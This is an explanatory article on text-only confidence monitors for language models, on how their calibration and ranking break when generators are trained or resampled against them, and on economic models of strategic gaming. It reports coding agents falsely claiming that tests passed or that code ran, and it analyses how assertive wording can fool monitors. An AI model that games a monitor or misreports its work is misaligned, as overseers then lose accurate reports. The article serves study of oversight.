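# Language models that adapt their answers to text-based confidence monitors

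## What a text-only confidence monitor is and when it is valid

A confidence monitor is a program, usually a language model itself, that estimates how likely another language model's answer is to be correct. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and in ordinary use nobody has the correct answer to compare. A text-only monitor uses only the question and the answer, with no reference answer and no access to the internal state of the model that wrote the answer (the generator).

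Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the longest river in France, and it replies that it is the Seine, at 777 kilometres. The length is right for the Seine, but the longest river is the Loire. A monitor takes the question and the reply as input and returns 0.3. At face value, that means about three in ten answers like this one are correct, though much depends on which answers count as similar.

A developer can show the score to the user as a confidence, withhold answers that score below some cutoff, or route those questions to a stronger, more expensive model. None of these uses changes the generator. The developer can also use the score as a reward, training the generator to produce higher-scoring answers, which changes the answers the monitor has to score. Developers also keep training generators for reasons unrelated to the monitor. After either kind of training, it is an open question whether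 answers scored 0.3 are still correct three times in ten.

### Building a monitor from past answers

To build a text-only confidence monitor, developers collect the generator's answers to questions with known solutions, label each answer right or wrong, and train a second model to predict the label from the text. The known solutions are needed only for labelling, not when the monitor is in use.

Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, built an early monitor of this kind, called APRICOT. They put 12,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset to a generator and kept its answers. In place of a plain right-or-wrong label, they grouped questions with similar meanings and used the generator's accuracy within each group as the number to predict. They then trained DeBERTaV3, a small model suited to classifying text, to predict that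 number from question and answer. On answers from Vicuna v1.5, a small open model, the monitor reached an AUC of 0.83 with a calibration error of 0.09. On answers from GPT-3.5 the figures were 0.72 and 0.06. (AUC measures how well scores rank right answers above wrong ones, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between the score and the observed accuracy. Both get a worked example below.)

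Ulmer (2024), in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, hid the answer from the monitor to test how much of its performance depends on the answer and how much on the difficulty of the question. For Vicuna on TriviaQA, AUC dropped from 0.83 to 0.74. For GPT-3.5, it dropped only from 0.72 to 0.71, so that monitor was mostly estimating question difficulty. This distinction matters because further training can change a generator's answers but not the questions people ask it.

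APRICOT learned from one generator at a time, but in *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) pooled answers from eight generators, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each generator wrote free-form answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and a grader with the answer key marked them. They then fine-tuned a single model, Qwen3-8B, on all the graded answers. The model is given the generator's name, the question and the response, and predicts "yes" or "no" for whether the response is correct. The confidence score is the probability it assigns to "yes".

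On answers from Llama3.1-8B, this monitor had an AUC of 0.890 and a calibration error of 0.023. Asking the same yes/no question without the fine-tuning gave an AUC of 0.807 and a calibration error of 0.219. The monitor also worked on generators that were not used in its training. On Phi-3-mini, it had an AUC of 0.876 and a calibration error of 0.017, slightly better than a monitor trained specifically on that model. In a test of withholding answers, it allowed 30% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own token-based confidence at a tolerated error rate of 5%.

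Xiao and colleagues also compared the monitor's AUC with different inputs. It was 0.781 with the question alone, 0.852 with the chosen answer letter added, and 0.890 with the full written response added. So some of the signal lies in how the generator phrases and elaborates its answer, which is presumably the easiest part for further training to alter. The generator's name, which is not strictly part of the text, contributed little to ranking. Removing it from the version with the question and answer letter lowered AUC from 0.852 to 0.847.

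In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a more recent monitor on answers from seven much stronger models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. They reported an AUC of 0.863 and a calibration error of 0.107. These figures aren't directly comparable with the MMLU ones because they chose benchmarks that strong models find hard, some with images. To test whether the monitor was only detecting hedges like "maybe", they removed hedge words from every answer, which changed AUC by less than 0.002. Inserting hedge words lowered AUC by about 0.02.

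The easiest text-only monitor to build is a reference-free judge, a language model prompted to label an answer correct or incorrect without being given the right answer. It needs no training, but it can perform poorly. On the test set that Hayes and colleagues used, their judge had an AUC of 0.532, barely above chance.

### Other sources of confidence

Several related methods need more access to the generator than a text-only monitor does. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys most of them. One method multiplies the probabilities that the generator assigned to each token (word or word fragment) of its answer, but those probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. Another trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the generator's internal activations as input, and this requires the generator's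 weights.

A monitor can measure agreement between repeated answers without access to the model's internals, but it needs more than one answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version for Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash that asks the question three more times and counts how many of the new answers match the original. Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, also changed the prompt by paraphrasing it or shuffling its sentences, then trained a simple model on how much the responses varied.

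Finally, the generator can state its confidence itself. Developers can train it to state calibrated confidence, but without that training its stated confidence tends to be too high. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in answers presented as their own with their confidence in answers presented as the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0% when the answer was presented as the user's and up to 60% when it was presented as the model's own.

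There is little evidence that a model can judge the correctness of its own answers better than an outside model can. Xiao and colleagues found that, after the same fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers with an AUC of 0.875, against 0.788 for Llama3-70B itself. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), deliberately weak outside classifiers using surface features of text matched or beat models' own sampled confidence on three of six benchmarks. Neither result shows that a text-only monitor matches a probe of internal activations.

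The monitor's input can still include the generator's stated confidence. If the reply about the Seine ends with "I am 95% sure", those words are part of the text. Ulmer deliberately added stated confidence to APRICOT's input, which reduced the calibration error for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA from 0.06 to 0.03 and left AUC at 0.72. The monitor is still text-only in that case, but its evidence now includes the generator's own estimate of its reliability.

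### Calibration, ranking and false positives

Take ten answers, five of them right, and three monitors that score them.

| Answers | Correct? | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | yes | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | no | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 6 | yes | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 7 to 10 | no | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **Calibration error** | | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| **AUC** | | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
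| **Wrong answers accepted at a cutoff of 0.6** | | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A monitor is calibrated if, for every score it gives, the fraction of answers that are correct equals the score. For example, 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. Monitor A is calibrated, since four of its five answers scored 0.8 are correct and one of its five scored 0.2 is. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between accuracy and mean score across groups of answers with similar scores, weighted by group size. For Monitor C the gaps are 0.1 and 0.5, which average to 0.30.

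Monitor B gives every answer a score of 0.5, the average accuracy. It is perfectly calibrated because half of those answers are right, but its scores are useless for telling which answers to trust. A monitor's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination, and AUC measures it. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The table allows 25 such pairs. Under Monitor A, the right answer has the higher score in 16 pairs, the same score in 8 and the lower score in 1, so the AUC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80. Under Monitor B, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.50. Monitor C ranks the answers in the same order as Monitor A, so it has the same AUC despite its bad calibration.

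Real methods can also be better calibrated yet worse at finding wrong answers. Hayes and colleagues statistically refitted generators' self-reported confidence to match observed accuracy, which gave a calibration error of 0.009 and an AUC of 0.644. Their trained monitor had a higher calibration error, 0.107, but was much better at finding wrong answers.

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a monitor accepts. It depends on the cutoff and should be read alongside the share of right answers accepted. Monitor B, for example, accepts no wrong answers at 0.6 because it accepts nothing. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) shows how high false-positive rates inflate measured accuracy, using questions about a class of solar cells on which only 20.4% of the answers were correct. Without the answer key, a judge based on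 Qwen3-8B accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers, so its accuracy estimate was 62.1%. A larger judge, Qwen3-14B, accepted 45.7% of the wrong answers, and its estimate was 48.4%.

### Valid for which answers?

These figures imply that only about a quarter of the answers that the Qwen3-8B judge accepted were right. If the same judge, with the same acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, had assessed a generator that is right 90% of the time, about 92% of the accepted answers would have been right. Whether a user has good reason to trust the judge's "yes" therefore depends on the generator's accuracy as well as on the judge.

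A monitor is valid only relative to a distribution of answers. Let D be a distribution over pairs of questions and answers. The monitor is calibrated on D if, for every score c, a fraction c of the pairs that receive that score are correct. Liu and colleagues define calibration this way, as an expectation over question and answer jointly. Because D depends on the model that generates the answers, replacing that model or training it further changes D, and an earlier measurement no longer establishes that the monitor is calibrated.

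A monitor that scored every right answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, wherever the answers came from, would avoid this problem. Real monitors give the same score to answers they cannot distinguish. Monitor A gives a score of 0.8 to four right answers and one wrong one. If the generator produces twice as many answers from this group in the same proportions, the score stays calibrated. But suppose further training changes answers 7 to 10 so that they also score 0.8 but are still wrong. The group now has nine answers, of which four, or 44%, are right. The monitor accepts all five wrong answers instead of one, and its AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.40, which is worse than chance.

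Suppose instead that training corrects answers 7 to 10 and they then score 0.8. Eight of the nine are now right, so a score of 0.8 is slightly too low. This also breaks calibration, but few people would object. The average score rises by the same amount in both scenarios, so we cannot tell from the scores alone which one has happened.

Milder shifts, such as a change of dataset, can also make a monitor poorly calibrated, even when nobody is training against it. When Xiao and colleagues moved their MMLU-trained monitor to TriviaQA, its AUC was good at 0.896, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for a monitor trained on TriviaQA. Refitting the scores on 5% of the new dataset reduced the error to 0.031. The method in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) requires a separate classifier for each dataset.

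The evidence on new generators is mixed. Xiao and colleagues found that calibration carried over better to unseen generators than to an unseen dataset. Hayes and colleagues found good ranking on thirteen unseen generators, with a mean AUC of 0.814, but the calibration error was between 0.21 and 0.30 on the four open models for which they tested recalibration. Before recalibration, their monitors behaved like Monitor C, ranking answers well but giving inaccurate probabilities. About 100 labelled answers per model were enough to reduce the error to 0.05 or 0.06. A likely reason for the difference between the studies is that Xiao and colleagues kept the exam fixed and tested generators broadly similar to those in training, whereas Hayes and colleagues trained largely on frontier models and then tested on models such as Mistral-7B. A monitor can also lose accuracy simply because a newer generator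 has replaced the old one.

### Training and selecting on a score

Changing the generator with the monitor's own score is different because it moves the answers towards whatever scores high. There are three common ways to do it.

In reinforcement learning from a score, the generator writes answers, the monitor scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle repeats with the adjusted generator.

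Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. A monitor can supply the pairs. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model judge its own answers without a reference and paired the answers it accepted with those it rejected.

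Best-of-n selection involves no training. The generator writes n answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The answers the user sees still have a different distribution from the generator's own, and the difference grows with n.

Researchers often measure the size of such a shift by the KL divergence between the new generator and the original. For a given question, it is the average, over answers y that the new generator writes, of

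ln [ P_new(y) / P_old(y) ].

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm, and it is zero when the distribution hasn't changed. Best-of-n produces a divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for n = 16. In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the generator close to the original. This limits how much the generator changes but doesn't determine what it learns. Two generators can have the same divergence from the original even if one has learned to give more correct answers and the other more convincing wrong ones.

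## Why a higher score need not mean a more accurate answer

There is a short argument that no generator can fool a good enough monitor, however its developers train it.

1. A question and an answer together settle whether the answer is correct. "The Loire" is the right reply to a question about the longest river in France, whichever model writes it.
2. Training changes how often a generator writes each answer. It doesn't change which answers are correct.
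3. An ideal monitor returns the exact probability that an answer is correct, given the question and the answer.
4. Its scores therefore stay right for every generator, including one that developers have trained to maximise them.

In symbols, the probability of meeting question x together with a correct answer y is

P(x) · P(y | x) · P(correct | x, y).

Training replaces the middle factor but doesn't change the last one, which is the ideal monitor, so the ideal monitor needs no update. With this monitor, a generator could raise its score only by writing answers that are more likely to be correct, so developers could train on the score without limit.

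Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) relied on a version of the second premise in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They studied reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and wanted to reuse old human judgements after the generator had changed. They weighted each judgement by the probability of that pair of answers under the new generator, divided by its probability under the old one. The probability that a person prefers one answer to the other cancels out of this ratio, because training the generator doesn't change what people prefer.

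They also showed why an ordinary reward model goes wrong even with unlimited data. They assumed that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. Training then finds the best approximation for the old generator's answers, but a different approximation would be best for the new answers.

### Wording as evidence about the writer

Text-only monitors have the same weakness. When a monitor can't work out whether the content of an answer is right, it can still score well by using the wording as evidence about the writer. If a generator tends to write "It is the Loire" when it has the fact and "I believe it may be the Loire" when it is guessing, tone predicts correctness. The calibrated score for assertive answers is then

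(how often the generator writes correct assertive answers) / (how often it writes assertive answers).

The score and the answer's accuracy both depend on the model that generated the answer, so the score can be wrong for a different model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression, in which an imperfect evaluator gives the same score to different behaviours, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score the same.

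Trained monitors probably gain less from tone alone than Xiao and colleagues suggest. Their monitor did better with the full written response than with only the answer letter, and they attribute this gain to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4". But the full response also includes reasoning, which a monitor can partly check. Consistent with a smaller role for tone, Hayes and colleagues found that removing hedge words barely changed their monitor's ranking.

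Phrasing can also reveal which model wrote an answer, so Xiao and colleagues left out the written response when they tested the effect of hiding the generator's name. They deliberately used the generator's track record, which developers of reward models usually avoid, since an answer shouldn't earn a reward just because the model that wrote it is often right.

### Claims a monitor could check and claims it can't

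Suppose an answer includes the false claim that 391 is prime. A few divisions would show that 391 = 17 × 23. If a monitor accepts the answer because it sounds competent, the mistake comes from limited computation. The text contains enough information to check the claim, so a stronger model or more time to reason could correct the mistake. Missing knowledge can be fixed too, since a monitor that doesn't know France's rivers could look them up.

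Suppose a generator writes some code and adds, "I ran the tests and they all pass." A true report and a false one can be identical, and then no amount of computation on the text can tell them apart, because the text lacks the necessary information. The best possible score is the fraction of such reports that are true, which depends on the generator's behavior. If 95% are true today and further training makes the generator add the sentence to everything it writes, the correct score for the same sentence changes. The argument for the ideal monitor therefore doesn't apply here, since its first premise is that the question and answer determine correctness.

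Claims of this kind matter more as language models work as agents, editing files and running commands. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the agent's report becomes the main account of what it did. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared such reports with records of the agents' actions. In one part of the study, six reports contradicted the records, and in four of those the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

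A judge that reads only the report can miss claims that the code doesn't support. In a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a research report by deepseek-v4-pro described a robustness check based on catalogues of 30 and 14 items, but the code contained no such catalogues. A language-model judge that did not compare the report with the code gave the report full marks on every dimension.

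Giving the monitor a log of the commands would make much of this a computational problem, provided the log comes from the system that ran them. The monitor would then no longer be text-only.

### When every answer becomes assertive

Suppose a monitor scores answers by their tone, and 60% of a generator's answers are assertive while 40% are hedged. If 80% of the assertive answers and 30% of the hedged ones are right, overall accuracy is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. After training on these answers, the monitor gives assertive ones a score of 0.8 and hedged ones 0.3. It is calibrated, and its AUC is 0.75.

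Developers then train the generator on the monitor's score. The generator learns to make every answer assertive and changes nothing else, so the monitor now gives every answer a score of 0.8, while accuracy is still 60%. At a cutoff of 0.5, the monitor used to accept 30% of wrong answers and now accepts all of them. Its AUC is 0.5 because every answer has the same score.

Retraining the monitor on the new answers restores only its calibration. It now gives every answer 0.6 and, like Monitor B in the earlier table, can't rank them, because the text no longer contains the hedges that indicated which answers were guesses. The ranking ability is lost completely only because the monitor relied on tone alone. A monitor that could check some of the content would keep part of it.

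The generator need not change much. If every right answer originally had an 80% chance of assertive wording and every wrong one a 30% chance, making all of them assertive gives a KL divergence of about 0.62 nats from the original generator.

### When the system returns only accepted answers

Scores can also become misleading even if the generator learns nothing new. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the generator answers 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones correctly. The monitor accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, whether the question is easy or hard. With one answer per question, accuracy is 50%, and 80% of the accepted answers are right. If the monitor scores accepted answers 0.8 and rejected answers 0.2, its scores are perfectly calibrated.

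Now the system keeps asking the generator for new answers until the monitor accepts one.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the monitor accepts an answer | 74% | 26% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a single answer | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Accuracy of an accepted answer to such a question | 97% | 31% | 64% |
| KL divergence, in nats | 0.30 | 1.35 | 0.82 |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 64%, so users get better answers. But accuracy among accepted answers falls from 80% to 64%, and every answer still carries a score of 0.8. With one attempt per question, 74% of the accepted answers were to easy questions, because the monitor rejected most answers to hard ones. With unlimited attempts, every question ends with an accepted answer, so half of them are to hard questions. (The KL divergence for each question is the natural logarithm of one over the acceptance rate.)

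An answer accepted at the first attempt is right 80% of the time, compared with 64% at the second, 48% at the third and 38% at the fourth. Each rejection is further evidence that the question is hard. A text-only monitor has no access to the number of attempts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming tasks. They used each task's standard unit tests to accept or reject programs, then checked the accepted programs against a much larger set of tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, 87% of programs were correct on the 58% of tasks they classed as easy, and 13% were correct on the 42% they classed as hard. The standard tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values in the calculation above, resampling until a program passes raises overall accuracy from 56% to 72% but lowers accuracy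 among accepted programs from 84% to 72%. Unit tests run the code, which a text-only monitor can't do, so the problem is not specific to judging by wording.

They also penalized wrong programs that pass. When this penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with no penalty for computation.

If the number of attempts is limited, the system sometimes returns no answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the success rate for a single task as the chance that the monitor accepts at least one answer, multiplied by the accuracy of accepted answers. In the example with easy and hard questions, four attempts produce an answer for 85% of questions, and 70% of those answers are right. A majority vote among more judges may not help. If most wrong answers get past most of the judges, voting makes false acceptances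 more common.

### Gaming, selection and improvement

An average score can rise because of gaming, as with tone, because of selection, or because the answers really improve. To illustrate improvement, suppose the model gives one answer to each of the same easy and hard questions, and training raises its accuracy on the hard ones from 10% to 50%. The monitor's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stay the same.

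| | Mean score | Accuracy | Accuracy among accepted answers | Wrong answers accepted, including discarded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming: all answers become assertive | 0.60 → 0.80 | 60% → 60% | 80% → 60% | 30% → 100% |
| Selection: repeat until accepted | 0.50 → 0.80 | 50% → 64% | 80% → 64% | 20% → 20% |
| Improvement on hard questions | 0.50 → 0.57 | 50% → 70% | 80% → 90% | 20% → 20% |

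Of the three changes, the improvement produces the largest gain in accuracy but the smallest gain in score. The monitor rejects a fifth of the newly correct answers and still gives accepted answers a score of 0.8, although 90% of them are right. A developer looking only at the mean score would rank the changes in the wrong order.

The developer can check whether a higher score reflects better accuracy by labelling a sample of the new generator's answers as correct or incorrect. If the mean score has risen but accuracy hasn't, the increase comes from gaming the monitor. If both have risen, the developer can compare the two increases. In the selection example, the score rises by 30 points and accuracy by 14, so 16 points of the score increase are spurious.

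Separating selection from gaming requires several labelled answers to each question from both the old and the new generator. Selection changes how often accepted answers appear, but not how often accepted answers to a given question are right, which stays at 97% for an easy question and 31% for a hard one. Gaming lowers that rate, because wrong answers that the monitor would have rejected now get through. The comparison also works when reinforcement learning has built the selection into the generator's weights and there are no discarded attempts to examine. A single training run can mix all three, and the labels then show only the net effect unless the sample is large.

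A monitor's average score does not always rise above the model's accuracy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) labelled all 25,600 answers that a small model wrote during a 100-step training run, and the judge's average score never exceeded the model's accuracy.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, which can occur together and call for different remedies.

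In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the score equals quality plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of score raises expected quality by Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)] points. If quality has twice the variance of noise, three extra points of score raise expected quality by two. Expected quality always rises with the score in this case, but more slowly.

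The selection example is closest to regressional Goodhart, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the easiest form to beat, by using Bayes' rule to correct for the expected error. That correction would work here if the monitor could distinguish hard questions from easy ones. It would score accepted answers 0.97 on easy questions and 0.31 on hard ones, and the average after selection would be 0.64, matching the accuracy. So calibration on average isn't enough to keep scores accurate after selection, but calibration for each question is. The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* suggests that the regressional form is only the error left by any imperfect measure and hardly deserves the name. That's a fair point about terminology, but a user who sees a score of 80% when the accuracy is 64% is still misled.

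The extremal form appears when optimisation moves into a region where nobody has observed the relationship between score and quality. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, so the model gives ever longer answers higher scores, even past the point where length helps. In their own experiments, quality eventually fell while the score kept rising. They suspected the extremal form because regressional error alone can't produce that pattern. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a mathematical bound that reflects the same problem, multiplying the reward model's error on its training data by a factor that grows as the generator moves towards answers that were rare in that data. The selection example involves no such move, since the monitor accepts the same kinds of answers as before.

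Tone is a case of the causal form of Goodhart's law. Knowing the answer makes a generator both more assertive and more often right, so tone and correctness are correlated, but changing the tone doesn't affect correctness. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selecting on a measure from intervening on it. In this example, 80% of answers are right if the developer keeps only those that were already assertive, compared with 60% if training makes every answer assertive. In the second case tone no longer varies, so Bayes' rule gives no basis for ranking answers by it.

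The adversarial form involves another agent with its own goals. It includes what Manheim and Garrabrant call cobra effects, after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. In their model, the regulator adds its measure to the agent's goal, and the agent raises the measure in a way the regulator hadn't considered. Training a generator on a monitor's score has the same structure if the generator counts as an agent. If the generator is only a program that the developer adjusts, the training is a causal failure by the developer.

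### Does fooling a monitor require intent?

A generator can make wrong answers score like right ones without any intent to do so, as the tone example shows. This differs from the everyday sense of "fooling" someone, which implies intent.

In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the algorithm compares each answer's score with the average. It raises the probability of answers above the average and lowers the rest, in proportion to the difference. The average score starts at 0.60. Assertive answers score 0.8, so the algorithm strengthens them by 0.20, and hedged answers score 0.3, so it weakens them by 0.30. The calculation doesn't use the truth of the answer, so it strengthens a wrong assertive answer as much as a right one. Repeated many times, this makes the generator assertive about everything. The generator needs no representation of the monitor or of the user's beliefs for this to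 happen. The algorithm only has to follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the generator's weights raise the expected score.

"Fooling" is best defined as making wrong answers score as if they were right. Developers can measure this with labels, but intent is much harder to establish. *DecepEval* (2026) includes a case in which an agent left a faulty function unchanged and reported that all tests were passing and the system was ready for release. The visible tests did not cover the fault, and hidden ones failed. The benchmark classifies this as "behavioral deception" rather than an ordinary error, based on the report and the state of the files. The label is reasonable for the behaviour, but a generator that had simply learned to end its reports with a claim of success could produce the same evidence.

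Intent could still matter for predicting how a generator will behave later. A generator that has only drifted towards assertive wording needs further training before it can exploit a different monitor. One that models the monitor might adapt to a new one from a description of how it works, or behave differently when it expects no monitoring. Gao and colleagues thought the models they used in 2022 were too weak for such strategies and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. Wang and colleagues argue that training on harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a model to treat satisfying the evaluator as a goal separate from the task.

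## Treating the generator as an agent that games a classifier

People also change their behaviour when a rule determines what they get, and economists and computer scientists have modelled this for decades. The models assume only that behaviour moves towards whatever brings the greatest net benefit, so they can describe a generator without assuming it has intentions. They also give conditions under which a monitor can stay accurate while the generator adapts to it. However, some of their assumptions fit people better than language models.

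### The classifier, the cost and the response

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, begin with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so an admissions office might want to count the books. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who know the number matters can fill an attic with unread books.

The paper models this as a game with two players. The designer moves first and publishes a classifier f, a rule that accepts or rejects each input. The other player, the contestant, knows f and may change an input x into a different input y at a cost c(x, y). The contestant's best response is the y that maximises

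f(y) − c(x, y).

The contestant leaves accepted inputs alone and changes a rejected one only if acceptance is worth more than the effort of reaching the easiest accepted input. The designer moves first and the contestant responds, which economists call a Stackelberg game. Moving first helps the designer, who can work out the contestant's response to every possible classifier before committing to one.

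The designer's task is easiest when costs are separable, meaning that

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

Books fit this form because going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and getting rid of books is free. With separable costs, whether an input can reach acceptance depends only on the lowest c₂ among accepted inputs. The designer can therefore replace any classifier with a cutoff on c₂ that ends up accepting the same people. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a nearly optimal cutoff from labelled examples. They also prove that for general costs, getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP.

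A cutoff on c₂ does not depend on any feature the generator can change without effort. If changing tone takes no effort, the best monitor in this model does not use tone, even if tone predicted correctness very well in past answers.

Hardt and colleagues judge the classifier against the original label, which makes sense for books because buying them doesn't make a child a better student. It makes less sense for a generator, because if training replaces "the Seine" with "the Loire" and the answer becomes right, the monitor should accept it. Models that allow for improvement, discussed below, use the label after the change.

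### Choosing a threshold in advance

Suppose that, before any training against the monitor, right answers score 0.6 or more and wrong answers score 0.5 or less, so a threshold of 0.55 separates them. Suppose also that acceptance adds 1 to the generator's utility, and that raising a score subtracts 5 per unit, whether the answer is right or wrong. (Hardt and colleagues count acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so acceptance is worth 2 in their version.) The largest increase worth making is then 1/5 = 0.2.

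The threshold of 0.55 now fails because every wrong answer that starts above 0.35 is worth raising past it. A threshold of 0.75 separates right answers from wrong ones again. Raising a wrong answer from 0.5 to 0.75 costs 1.25, which isn't worth it, but raising a right answer from 0.6 to 0.75 costs 0.75, which is.

But suppose polishing a wrong answer costs only 2 per unit. The best-placed wrong answer, which starts at 0.5, can then reach 1.0, while the worst-placed right answer, which starts at 0.6, still can't get past 0.8. No threshold separates them any more. The table gives the limits for these two answers.

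| Cost per unit for wrong answers | Cost per unit for right answers | Value of acceptance | Wrong answer's limit | Right answer's limit | Thresholds that separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 to just under 0.80 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 to just under 0.80 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | none |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |

In general, a threshold exists if

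(highest wrong score) + v/k_wrong < (lowest right score) + v/k_right,

where v is the value of acceptance and k the cost per unit. If the costs are equal, the original gap between right and wrong answers is enough. If wrong answers are cheaper to polish, the gap has to make up the difference, and the difference grows with v. In the last row, doubling the reward for acceptance removes a separation that was possible before.

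Real monitors start with no such gap. Even one with an AUC of 0.89 scores some wrong answers above some right ones. When the starting scores overlap, perfect separation requires gaming to take more effort for wrong answers than for right ones. In that case, gaming can even improve separation. Suppose a right and a wrong answer both start at 0.5, and raising the score by one unit takes 5 units of effort for the right answer and 10 for the wrong one. A threshold of 0.65 then separates them.

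### Costly signals and cheap talk

Spence's model of hiring in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) depends on the same condition. An employer can't tell productive workers, worth 2, from less productive ones, worth 1. An amount y of education costs a productive worker y/2 and a less productive worker y. The employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least y\* and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker gets no education if 2 − y\* < 1, and a productive worker gets y\* if 2 − y\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold for any y\* between 1 and 2. The employer can then identify the productive workers perfectly by their education, although in this example education hasn't made anyone more productive. If education cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

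Some equilibria are more wasteful than others. A requirement of 1.9 reveals as much as one of 1.1 but costs productive workers more. The threshold of 0.75 has a similar drawback, because right answers that start at 0.6 also need some polish to pass.

Spence points out that people who acquire an education needn't think of themselves as signalling; they only have to respond to the wages on offer. Similarly, a generator can fool a monitor without intending to.

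A written derivation can work as a signal, like education in Spence's model. A generator that has solved the problem can easily write out the steps, while one that hasn't must invent steps that pass whatever checks the monitor can run. Tone doesn't separate the two in this way, because "It is the Seine" is as easy to write as "It is the Loire", whichever is correct.

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't itself affect the sender's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver whose interests differ somewhat. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which interval the truth lies in. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) illustrates why with a sender who knows whether a quantity is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 and wants the receiver's estimate to be 3/16 too high. If the receiver believed every report, a sender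 who knew the value was 0 would report 1/4, because 1/4 is only 1/16 from the preferred estimate and 0 is 3/16 from it. The receiver therefore can't rely on exact reports, but can sometimes rely on a coarse report of "low" or "high".

A generator has even less reason to be candid if its only reward is acceptance. Wolitzky notes that when the sender wants acceptance whatever the truth, every equilibrium is uninformative. That result assumes the receiver has already adjusted, like the retrained monitor in the earlier example where every answer became assertive. (Generators that gain from being judged accurately are a different case.)

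Comparisons are a partial exception. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 by truthfully naming the better good. A generator might likewise indicate the better of two candidate answers even if it would overstate the quality of both. But the seller does equally well by naming either good, so a slight preference for selling one of them could lead the seller to lie.

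*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk as one extreme and verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie, as the other. Many cases fall between them. To a text-only monitor, a coding agent's statement that it ran the tests is cheap talk, while a log from the system that ran them is close to verifiable. A derivation is somewhere in the middle, and becomes more verifiable as the monitor gets better at checking steps.

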